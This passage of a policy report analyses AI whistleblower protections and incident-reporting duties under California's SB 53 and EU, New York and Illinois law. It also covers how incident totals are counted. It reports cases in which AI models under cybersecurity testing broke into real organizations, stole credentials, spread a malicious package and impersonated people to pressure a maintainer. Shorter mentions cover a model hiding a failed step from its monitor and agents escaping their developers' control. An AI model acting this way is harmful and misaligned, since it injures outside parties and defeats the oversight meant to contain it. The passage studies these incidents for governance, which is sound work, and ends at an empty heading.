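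The general law gives employees much less protection for revealing events that developers have no duty to report. In the earlier example of 20 dangerous events, the definitions covered five, and developers reported four. Any employee could safely reveal the one that a developer illegally withheld. The other 15 involved no violation, so only covered employees could report them under SB 53, and only if the events showed a catastrophic danger. California's protections therefore help staff expose non-compliance more than they help fill gaps in the law's scope. They do help a little with those gaps, because an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that one of the 15 was reportable would have protection.

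Until the 15-day deadline passes, a developer that has not reported an ordinary incident has not broken the law. Even then, an employee may not know whether the company has filed a report, because incident reports are confidential. LawAI sees a useful side effect in this, since a company that wants to prevent mistaken complaints has a reason to tell its staff when it reports an incident.

Section 1102.5 covers employees only. A contractor who learns of the same concealed incident has no protection under it.

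### How the bill lost its contractors

The 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have protected any employee, contractor, adviser or board member, according to the San Francisco Public Press. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would also have forbidden a developer's contractors and subcontractors to stop their own employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so.

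SB 53 began in 2025 mainly as a whistleblower bill. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the first draft applied to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing. It protected people who reported misleading statements or a risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Public Press reports that early drafts covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. In June, the experts Newsom had convened recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

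The July 8 version had a separate clause for outside firms, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The clause would have barred a developer from using a contract to stop a firm that helped it assess or manage catastrophic risk from reporting a danger or violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. It also covered the firm's employees. As the committee summarized it, the clause did not mention retaliation, so a developer might still have been free to drop a firm that spoke up.

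Between September 2 and September 5, amendments removed that clause and replaced the broad group of protected people with covered employees. The committee noted in its September analysis that third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, would have no protection. The bill also dropped some of the dangers that staff could report. The July version had covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and had counted helping a person carry out a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. One change, however, widened the definition by lowering the threshold for deaths from more than 100 to more than 50.

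Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had warned Senator Wiener's team about the harm insiders could cause by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and organizations but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The public record therefore shows what the companies wanted, but not who proposed the final wording or whether anyone argued specifically for removing contractors.

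### The European directive and the federal bill

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also covers job applicants, former workers, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. As LawAI notes, the directive extends protection to family members, which could matter in places where both partners often work in AI.

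Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reports in November 2025, so for about eight months people could use it before they had this protection.

The directive protects someone who reports a breach or potential breach of EU law and had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. Unlike SB 53, the directive sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten, but it does not cover a danger that involves no actual or potential breach. This limit matters less for the most capable models, because their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who sees a provider ignoring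 a grave danger can therefore usually describe that as a breach.

Geography is a bigger limit. Because the directive works through the national laws of member states, it can help an American developer's staff in Dublin or Paris but is unlikely to help someone the same company dismisses in San Francisco.

US Senator Charles Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to show that anyone had broken the law or that a minimum amount of harm was likely. The bill would also void agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. It had not become law when Luskin wrote in October 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters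 will have to reintroduce it.

### Six people who might speak

The table applies these rules to six people connected with one large frontier developer. The California columns show the result if California law governs their work, and the European column shows the result if a member state's law does.

| Person | SB 53: a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | California's general law: a violation | EU directive: a breach of the AI Act | Federal bill, if enacted |
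|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator on staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities researcher on staff | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer on staff | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former risk evaluator | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Self-employed red-teamer | No, unless legally an employee | No, unless legally an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Data worker employed by a staffing firm | No | Yes, against the staffing firm | Yes | Probably |

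Suppose a capabilities researcher, who works on making models better at long tasks, sees a model hide a failed step from the software that monitors it. If she reasonably believes that this was a critical safety incident and that the company illegally failed to report it, general whistleblower law protects her. If she knows that the event did not qualify, only SB 53 could protect her, and she would have to argue that a researcher who notices dangerous behavior is "responsible for" addressing it. Her employer could strengthen that argument by instructing all researchers to flag such behavior, or weaken it by assigning the whole task to a safety team.

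**The security engineer** has a stronger case because the Labor Code defines an incident more broadly. Protecting weights from theft directly addresses the risk of unauthorized access, even if the likely harm is financial. An engineer who only manages employees' laptops has a weaker case.

**The former evaluator** may be the most likely of the six to speak. Four people with experience at large technology companies testified about AI at a Senate hearing in September 2024, and three of them had resigned or lost their positions in disputes over safety or ethics. SB 53 refers in the present tense to "an employee responsible for" certain risks and has no provision for people who have left. Its ban on contracts that prevent protected disclosures may still help, because an evaluator who signed such a contract on the last day of work could argue that it was unlawful when signed.

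One witness, former OpenAI employee William Saunders, described an agreement under which departing staff would lose all their equity unless they promised not to criticize the company. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address equity. A court might decide that the threat of losing it "prevents" a disclosure to the Attorney General, but a former employee with most of their savings in company shares would take a large risk by relying on that. Another witness, Helen Toner, had been on OpenAI's board. SB 53 would not have protected her even while she served, because board members are not employees either.

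**The red-teamer** has spent six months testing one developer's models from its offices. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are an employee. California's test for employment makes that argument plausible. With some exceptions, the state's Labor Code treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. A company that builds AI models would find it hard to prove that testing them is outside its usual business. A specialist who tests models for several companies through her own firm would be much easier to classify as a contractor. Either tester would find out whether she was protected only after losing the work and going to court.

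**A data worker** who rates a model's answers for a staffing firm notices that the developer has told raters to delete examples of a dangerous behavior. SB 53 covers the developer's employees, but she is employed by the staffing firm. California's general whistleblower law bars the staffing firm from firing her for reporting a violation, but the developer could ask the firm to take her off the project. To be protected against the developer, she would have to show that it was also her employer. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for employers, warns that the state's rules on joint employers are expansive. These protections are unlikely to help her if she does the same work in Nairobi or Manila, because the Labor Code governs employment under California law.

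### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors in the RAISE Act, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation. The final Act dropped these protections, but the state's general whistleblower law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. That law also covers former employees and individual independent contractors.

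New York therefore protects more people than California does. The capabilities researcher, the former evaluator and the red-teamer could all report a serious danger in New York. LawAI adds that a danger of significant harm to one person is enough, so it need not threaten more than 50 people. But New York's law has no anonymous channel like the one in SB 53. Workers also normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

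Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee, so its AI law also leaves out contractors. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has filled part of the gap by protecting employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The capabilities researcher would probably be protected under that act for reporting a danger that breaks no law, while a genuinely independent contractor would not.

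### Do contractors outnumber employees?

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that contractors in the AI industry "often outnumber employees", but gave no figure or source. The claim is plausible for some large technology companies. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and about 102,000 full-time employees. That count included people whose work had nothing to do with AI, and it does not establish the ratio at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer in 2026.

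The answer also depends on whether one counts people or hours worked, and a journalist could accurately use either. A developer with 4,000 employees might pay 10,000 people to rate its models' answers for two hours a week each. These raters would outnumber the employees by more than two to one, but their hours would add up to those of 500 full-time workers, an eighth of the company's own staff.

Neither count measures how many contractors would know about an incident. Most raters see isolated answers from a model and would not notice if it escaped a test environment, but a dozen red-teamers with early access to an unreleased model might notice before anyone on staff. LawAI reports that frontier companies frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and sometimes for longer engagements in important roles such as management. This is better evidence than any workforce-wide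 ratio that the exclusion matters, though LawAI does not measure how common these arrangements are.

The Legislature could get a more useful figure by requiring developers' internal-use summaries to include the number of people with access to unreleased models or monitoring logs, and how many of them are not employees. A company that controls access to its models should have that information already. The figure would still leave out incidents at contractors' own sites, where the developer may not control access.

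### The case for a narrow definition

Gandhi defended the final definition as a balance between protecting the public and companies' trade secrets. He argued that if too many people qualify, more of them may use the protections unfairly. Frontier developers do have valuable secrets, such as training methods, and contractors may later work for a rival.

SB 53 limits this risk because it does not protect someone who speaks to a competitor or a newspaper, and it keeps staff reports confidential. Federal trade-secret law already gives individuals, including contractors, immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, though a contractor who does so may still lose the work. The companies' concern is stronger for reports of dangers that break no law, because that immunity does not cover them. The state could respond by letting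 only trained staff handle such reports.

A second argument for a narrow definition is that it produces better reports. LawAI counts this as an advantage of SB 53, since people whose job is to manage the risk of incidents are well placed to judge an incident. Someone who sees only part of a project can easily be wrong. For example, a data worker might come across a transcript in which a model plots against its developer, without knowing that researchers had designed a test to provoke that behavior.

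But this argument supports a test based on what people do, and SB 53 adds one based on who employs them. A contracted red-teamer assesses the risk of incidents every day, and may know more about a model than a covered employee who writes policy documents. If the Legislature replaced "employee" with "person" in the definition, the red-teamer would qualify, but most data workers still would not. People who merely guess would also remain unprotected, because the law would still require reasonable cause.

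Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued in their letter on the September version that existing state law was already robust and that tying protection to illegal acts made it clear what was covered. Researchers trying something new may disagree in good faith about what counts as a danger. The groups also objected to a special rule for one industry and pointed to other laws that already protect employees, such as the Labor Code's section on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

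Those two laws would rarely help. The Labor Code section concerns workplace safety, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud against shareholders. Neither clearly protects an evaluator who reports that a model might help someone make a pathogen, if the company hasn't broken any rules or misled investors. The experts convened by Newsom had warned in June 2025 that a company can create a clear risk without violating any law, for instance by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 has since made it illegal for large developers, but not smaller ones, to break their own frameworks.

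The narrow definition also leaves employers' duties somewhat unclear. A frontier developer must notify every covered employee of their rights, so it has to decide which employees are covered. If it doesn't notify its security engineers and a court later rules that they are covered, it has broken the law. The safest course is to notify everyone. Greenberg Traurig describes the notice as going to all employees, and advises developers to check their contracts with outside firms as well. If the definition included all staff, companies would not have to decide who is covered.

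The better objection to including contractors is that the routine end of a contract can look like retaliation. A developer may hire 40 red-teamers for six weeks before a launch and need only ten of them for the next one. Any of the other 30 who had raised a concern could claim retaliation, and under SB 53's rules the developer might then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had other reasons for not rehiring them. Companies might respond by hiring fewer outside testers, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem. Contracts with fixed end dates and written renewal criteria would reduce disputes but not prevent all of them.

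The Legislature could avoid most of this by restoring the July 2025 clause that banned gag rules for outside firms and their staff. Developers could still choose whom to rehire without having to defend each decision in court. A red-teamer who earned most of her income from one developer would still risk losing it by going to the Attorney General, but she would no longer have to worry that the developer would sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

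## Incidents in the systems of contractors and outside evaluators

An outside firm that tests a model may hold the only record of what the model did. SB 53 still requires the developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier ...", wherever it happens. The testing firm has no duty to report, because it has not trained a frontier model. If the firm finds an incident and does not tell the developer, the developer may never learn of it.

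In 2026, models from four large developers attacked real organizations or people during tests that involved an outside evaluator. The cases differ in who found the problem first and who told whom.

### Tests in Irregular's environment

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks to test how well AI models can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

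Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations during tests that Anthropic ran jointly with another company, Irregular. Anthropic could read the transcripts and wrote the instructions, which told Claude that it had no internet access. Irregular supplied the test environment, which did have internet access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

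The fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

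The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three cases. It notified Irregular on July 27, so in this case the developer knew before the evaluator did.

Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during tests in May, and Google learned of this from the evaluator, Irregular, at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). In one test, the fictional company again had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, it found credentials in public repositories. Google said the model stopped each time once it identified the company as real.

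Google made sure the three companies knew about the breaches but did not announce them publicly, because it judged that the model had done no damage. It confirmed the breaches on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal revealed them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, but does not specify which ones.

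The public learned of Meta's case from a press report too. The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company, and Meta's statement followed, according to Shepparton News. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) had disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in a post the day before. In a test by one of them, Irregular, an OpenAI model exploited a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

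### The UK institute's 122 runs

OpenAI's other partner was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

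In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI has found no resulting harm.

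AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its findings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates the publication to August 4.

| Models and test | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
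| Anthropic's, with Irregular | From April | July 23–24, by Anthropic | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Google's, with Irregular | May | Irregular told Google at the end of July | By September 18 | Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| Meta's, with Irregular | Not given | Not given | August 5 | The Information, then Meta |
| OpenAI's, with Irregular | Not given | Not given | August 4 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at AISI | July 25–28 | July 28, by AISI | August 4 | AISI and OpenAI |

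### Whether any reporting law applied

Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. It very likely did not cover the other cases either, because nobody reported a physical injury or damage near $1 billion, and no account describes a model deceiving its own developer. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

The European position is less clear because these intrusions may not have been serious enough to count. The Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta declined. The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that, as of mid-August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

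SB 53's deception category applies only when a model deceives its developer, but a model that falsified logs in an outside evaluator's environment would be deceiving the evaluator. Read literally, the Act could require a report if this happened on OpenAI's machines but not on Irregular's. The argument that no report is required would be weaker if the developer relied on the evaluator's logs for its own monitoring.

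Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 avoids this problem. It defines a control incident in terms of the limits that an agent's operator set (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), and an evaluator that runs the agent could be its operator.

### When the developer has discovered an incident

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define the word. Suppose an evaluator's test injures someone on March 2. The developer receives a copy of the logs on March 3, but nobody reads it. The evaluator's engineer recognizes the attack on March 9, and the firm tells the developer on April 6. If only the developer's actual knowledge counts, the report is due on April 21. If the evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's, it is due on March 24. If "discovering" includes what the developer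 should have learned by reading the logs at once, it is due on March 18.

The first date fits the ordinary meaning of "discover" best, but California's general law of agency offers some support for the second. The state's Civil Code treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows and ought to pass on. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and under its control, so a red-teamer who follows a developer's daily instructions might qualify. Irregular is harder to classify, since it tests models for its customers but designs its own scenarios. AISI, a foreign public body that publishes its own findings, is clearly not an agent of Anthropic or OpenAI.

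A more independent evaluator's findings deserve more trust, but its knowledge of an incident is less likely to trigger the developer's reporting deadline.

Treating an incident as discovered while its logs are still unread would sometimes be harsh. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the attacks in six of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and notes that the attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring tools are little help because they flag the hacking that the model is supposed to do. But once Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, it found all three cases in only two days. It would be reasonable to expect developers to run that check after every test meant to be offline.

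Federal health-privacy rules are an example of how a law can cover incidents at contractors. A hospital's contractor must tell the hospital about a data breach within 60 days of discovering it. The hospital's own deadline runs from the day the contractor tells it, unless the contractor is legally its agent, in which case the deadline runs from the contractor's discovery. Each is treated as having discovered any breach it would have found with reasonable diligence.

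### What a contract can require

A developer can fill much of this gap through its contract with the evaluator. The contract could require the evaluator to call a named person within 24 hours of finding a suspected incident, keep the logs for a fixed period and let the developer search them. It could also specify who warns the victim. Irregular has said it will work with customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's setup. That would address the misunderstanding about internet access but would not establish who reports what.

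A contract can also delay information. A developer that doesn't want its reporting deadline to start running could ask for all findings in a final report due months later, or forbid the evaluator to contact the state. SB 53's ban on gag clauses does not cover outside firms.

California cannot enforce a private contract, but it has some indirect influence through a large developer's published framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require the company to promise that evaluators will report within a day. If the framework does promise this and the company never asks them to, the state can seek a fine against the company for not following its framework.

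An evaluator, like any member of the public, can also file a report with California, but it risks losing a customer by doing so.

### When nobody reports

The state laws clearly require the developer to report, but a developer may not consider an attack launched from someone else's machines its own incident. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration in its statement, while US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta's chief executive, questioned Meta's own safeguards and monitoring over the same event. The evaluator has no legal duty to report and may have promised confidentiality, so it can easily leave the matter to its customer.

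Google did not comment on the problem until September, although Irregular had told all affected laboratories about it in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In early August, Irregular declined to tell reporters whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The best public clue to Google's involvement was Irregular's website, which listed Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out. Irregular wrote in its own account later that month that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented.

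Google considered the matter and decided not to announce it. There is no sign that Google and Irregular each thought the other would report it. But if a reporting law had applied and Google had misread the law, nobody else would have had a duty to correct the mistake.

An incident could also go unreported when an evaluator tests several developers' models. One agent in AISI's runs left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. If an agent running on one company's model prepared an attack, and an agent running on another company's model carried it out and injured someone, each company could blame the other's model and not report the injury. GovAI's proposals for attributing actions to particular agents and preserving data would help, but only if they also covered evaluators' logs.

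### When both report

AISI and OpenAI both disclosed the British runs. If a similar test produced a reportable incident, California could receive a report from each developer and another from AISI. AISI writes that the 19 actions it reported "were not separate incidents". Without that guidance, someone could count one, two, ten or 19 incidents, depending on whether they counted evaluations, developers, runs or actions.

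The Irregular cases are harder to count. Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and "are not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios and affected three organizations.

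Irregular is right that the developers' victim counts may overlap. It reports that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Anthropic and Google each counted three victims, and Meta and OpenAI each described one, for a total of eight. If the company that owns that domain appears in all four accounts, there were only five victims. Outsiders cannot check this because the developers have not named the victims.

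Public databases have the same difficulty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It has two entries dated August 6 for what appears to be the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, so a reader could easily take them for two events. The AI Incident Database lists Meta's case separately from the one involving Anthropic's research model. That is reasonable if each break-in counts as an incident, but it would be wrong under Irregular's definition.

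### Ways to prevent both errors

The simplest reform is to make developers obtain reports from their contractors. The law could require every testing contract to include prompt notice and access to logs. The developer's reporting period could begin a fixed time after the contractor finds the incident, whether or not the contractor has told the developer. Developers would have a strong reason to choose evaluators that report quickly. The state would still receive one report from one company, and the rule would reach a firm in Tel Aviv through its American customer. However, the developer would still decide whether the event qualifies, and the law would need an exception for bodies such as AISI, which a developer cannot command.

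A direct duty on evaluators would give the state a second source, which matters most when a developer is slow or evasive. But an evaluator may not know how much computing power went into an unreleased model, so it could struggle to tell whether the law covers that model. Evaluators also have a reason to hide their own mistakes; Irregular, for example, would have been reporting a failure in its own environment. California would have trouble enforcing the duty against a firm with no presence in the state, and could not realistically impose it on the British government. If the developer and the evaluator both complied, the state would also receive two reports of the same incident.

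A shared identifier would deal with duplicate reports. The state would give a random number to whoever first reported an incident, and the developer, the evaluator and the victim would all cite it. Software security already uses a common numbering system so that different companies can refer to the same vulnerability. The record would need separate entries for the cause, the models and the organizations affected, so that one misconfigured test that harmed five organizations appeared as one incident with five victims. The identifier would not reveal incidents that nobody reported, and officials would still have to merge records when two parties reported before speaking to each other.

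The developer's duty and the identifier work well together, with a small duty on evaluators in case the developer does not report. An evaluator would tell the developer about an incident within a day or two. If the developer had not supplied an incident number by its own deadline, the evaluator would send the state a short notice with the date, the developer's name and a sentence on what happened. The developer could reply that the event did not qualify, but officials would know that someone had made that judgment and could ask for the reasons.

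### Could new duties deter outside testing?

Developers are mostly free to decide whether to use outside evaluators, so they could respond to new reporting duties by testing in-house, where fewer outsiders would see what went wrong. This shift would show up in large developers' transparency reports, but California sets no minimum for outside testing.

Evaluators might also avoid the tests most likely to cause incidents. Irregular argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A firm that feared penalties for every unexpected connection might run all its tests offline and learn less about what criminals could do with a model. Irregular is also short of time, usually having 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations.

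The legal risk may worry evaluators more than the paperwork. Hoefer warns that a candid report, which sets out what failed and who knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A report could also expose the customer that pays the evaluator. Security experts criticized Irregular's account as evasive and full of excuses, which will not encourage other firms to report.

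There would probably be few reports, since the attacks occurred so rarely. AISI showed that an evaluator can investigate and publish within a week, though it has no paying customers to lose. Irregular has paying customers and has never published a total number of incidents, so commercial evaluators seem unlikely to volunteer enough information without some legal duty.

The design of the duty affects how much testing it would deter. Fining evaluators would be most likely to deter it, especially at small firms that cannot afford a legal team. If the state fined only developers for late reports, and barred regulators from using an evaluator's notice to penalize the evaluator, an honest firm would have little to fear from sending one. An organization that a model had hacked could still sue the firm, but that risk exists whether or not the firm reports the intrusion.

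## Official totals and voluntary disclosures

On January 1, 2027, two California offices must send the Legislature and the governor their first reports on the information they have received under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services covers critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General covers disclosures by developers' staff. The reports will contain the first official figures under any of the three state laws, but those figures may not reliably measure how often advanced AI goes wrong.

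### What California will count

The California Legislature's Act calls for the Office of Emergency Services to report "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its last report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, lists January 1 as the annual due date. The first report should cover all incidents reviewed since the law took effect at the start of 2026, because there is no earlier report. The Act does not expressly require an incident count, but the office would find it hard to aggregate incidents without giving one.

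An incident counts toward the official total once the office has reviewed it. The office must review developers' reports, so the total will include those incidents. It may ignore a report from the public, so if a hacked company reports a break-in and staff never review it, the total will omit the break-in. On a literal reading, the total also omits an event that a developer reports but the office decides was not a critical safety incident. Incidents are counted by date of review, so one from December 2026 that a developer reports in January 2027 would first appear in the report due in January 2028.

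The Attorney General's figure includes only reports that covered employees made under SB 53's staff protections and that the Attorney General has reviewed. It leaves out tips from contractors, reports by employees who relied on the general whistleblower law, complaints through a company's internal channel and disclosures to federal authorities. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so calls that another agency reviews might not count either.

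Adding the two offices' figures together would produce a meaningless number, because the Attorney General's is a count of reports and the other is a count of incidents. Five colleagues who write separately about the same escaped model could add five to the Attorney General's figure. If the developer also reported the escape, that would add one to the other figure. An employee might also report a misleading statement by the company when no incident has occurred.

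Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the incident reports lawmakers receive may contain redactions. If the Attorney General reviewed only one staff report in a year, publishing any detail beyond the count might identify the person who wrote it.

### Reports on smaller models

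SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold. But all four of the Act's categories of critical safety incident depend on a frontier model, so strictly speaking a smaller model cannot have one. This inconsistency makes it unclear whether the reports would count toward the official total. Under the strict reading, the office could accept a report but leave it out of the total.

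The better reading of the Act includes voluntary disclosures in the official totals. The Act's encouragement to make these disclosures would achieve little if no incident could fit its description, and courts must construe the Act liberally. The office must review critical safety incident reports from frontier developers, and its annual report covers those it has reviewed.

Including voluntary reports in the official total would make it harder to interpret. Suppose the office counts nine incidents in one year, six that developers had to report and three that they reported voluntarily. If the same incidents occur the next year but developers stop making voluntary reports, the total falls to six, and a reader would wrongly conclude that incidents had fallen by a third.

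The office can prevent this by showing voluntary reports separately, but it would need to know which reports are voluntary. None of the four items that the Act requires on the reporting form covers computing power. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the reporting portal, lists only incident reports and internal-use summaries as submissions, with no category for voluntary reports. One extra question on the form would let the office identify them.

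The encouragement applies only to frontier developers. A startup that has not trained a model above the threshold would have to report as a member of the public, and the office could decline to review its report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's first annual report is due from DIGIT, the state's new AI office, on January 1, 2028. DIGIT must give anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a commentary for the insurance industry. The report goes to the governor, the legislative leaders of both parties and senior members of two technology committees. New York has no equivalent of the California Attorney General's report, because its Act has no section on staff disclosures.

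Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General, so a statewide total would have to exclude duplicates. The duty begins in January 2027 on the earlier reading of its start date, so there can be no full year of figures before 2028.

The state totals cannot be added together to get a national total, because a developer covered by all three laws may have to report the same incident three times. The states also treat federal reporting differently. California and New York may both let developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own, but according to IRMI, developers that do so in New York must still send the state copies of their reports. California has no such requirement. If several developers switched to a federal rule, California's total could fall to zero while New York's stayed the same.

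### The arithmetic behind a total

Four quantities determine how many incidents developers report:

reported total = events × share in scope × share detected × share reported

Each share applies to the events left after the previous step. Take an invented year with 250 events in which a model escaped its developer's controls. The law's definition covers 4 percent of them, developers detect 80 percent of those, and they report 75 percent of what they detect:

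250 × 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6

Ten events are in scope, developers detect eight, and the state hears about six. Completeness is 2.4 percent.

If every developer reported every in-scope event it detected, the total would rise from 6 to 8. If developers also detected every in-scope event, the total would reach 10, the most that enforcement and better monitoring could achieve together. If legislators instead widened the definition to cover 40 percent of events and nothing else changed, the total would be 60.

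In practice, developers would probably detect a smaller share of events under the wider definition, because the 90 events it adds are less harmful than the original ten and may be harder to notice. If developers detected only 40 percent of the additional events, they would detect 44 in all and report 33, which is still more than five times the original total.

A total of zero is even harder to interpret, because a failure at any step produces it.

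| Reason for the zero | Events | In scope | Detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models were safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The definition was too narrow | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers did not notice | 250 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers did not comply | 250 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The state sees only the last column. A total of zero can also occur by chance. If a state receives one report a year on average, and the incidents are independent, it will receive none in about 37 percent of years.

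California may soon publish a figure like this. Its officials have concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, so a state office could report no incidents in January. But the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

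The two figures would be compatible because "losing control" in the complaint need not involve an injury, while SB 53's loss-of-control category requires one. The 80 is also an allegation about one company, and the available accounts do not explain what counts as one loss of control. Attorney General Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

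A rising total can also mislead. Suppose models become safer and the 250 dangerous events fall to 150, but legislators widen the definition to cover 40 percent of events in the same year. The total still rises from 6 to 36. California's figures could jump for the same reason if the Legislature adopts the November recommendations to expand incident reporting.

Better monitoring has a similar effect. In the original example, if the monitoring duty that OpenAI requested in August raised the share detected from 40 to 80 percent, the total would double from 3 to 6 even though the models behaved the same.

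### What companies volunteered in 2026

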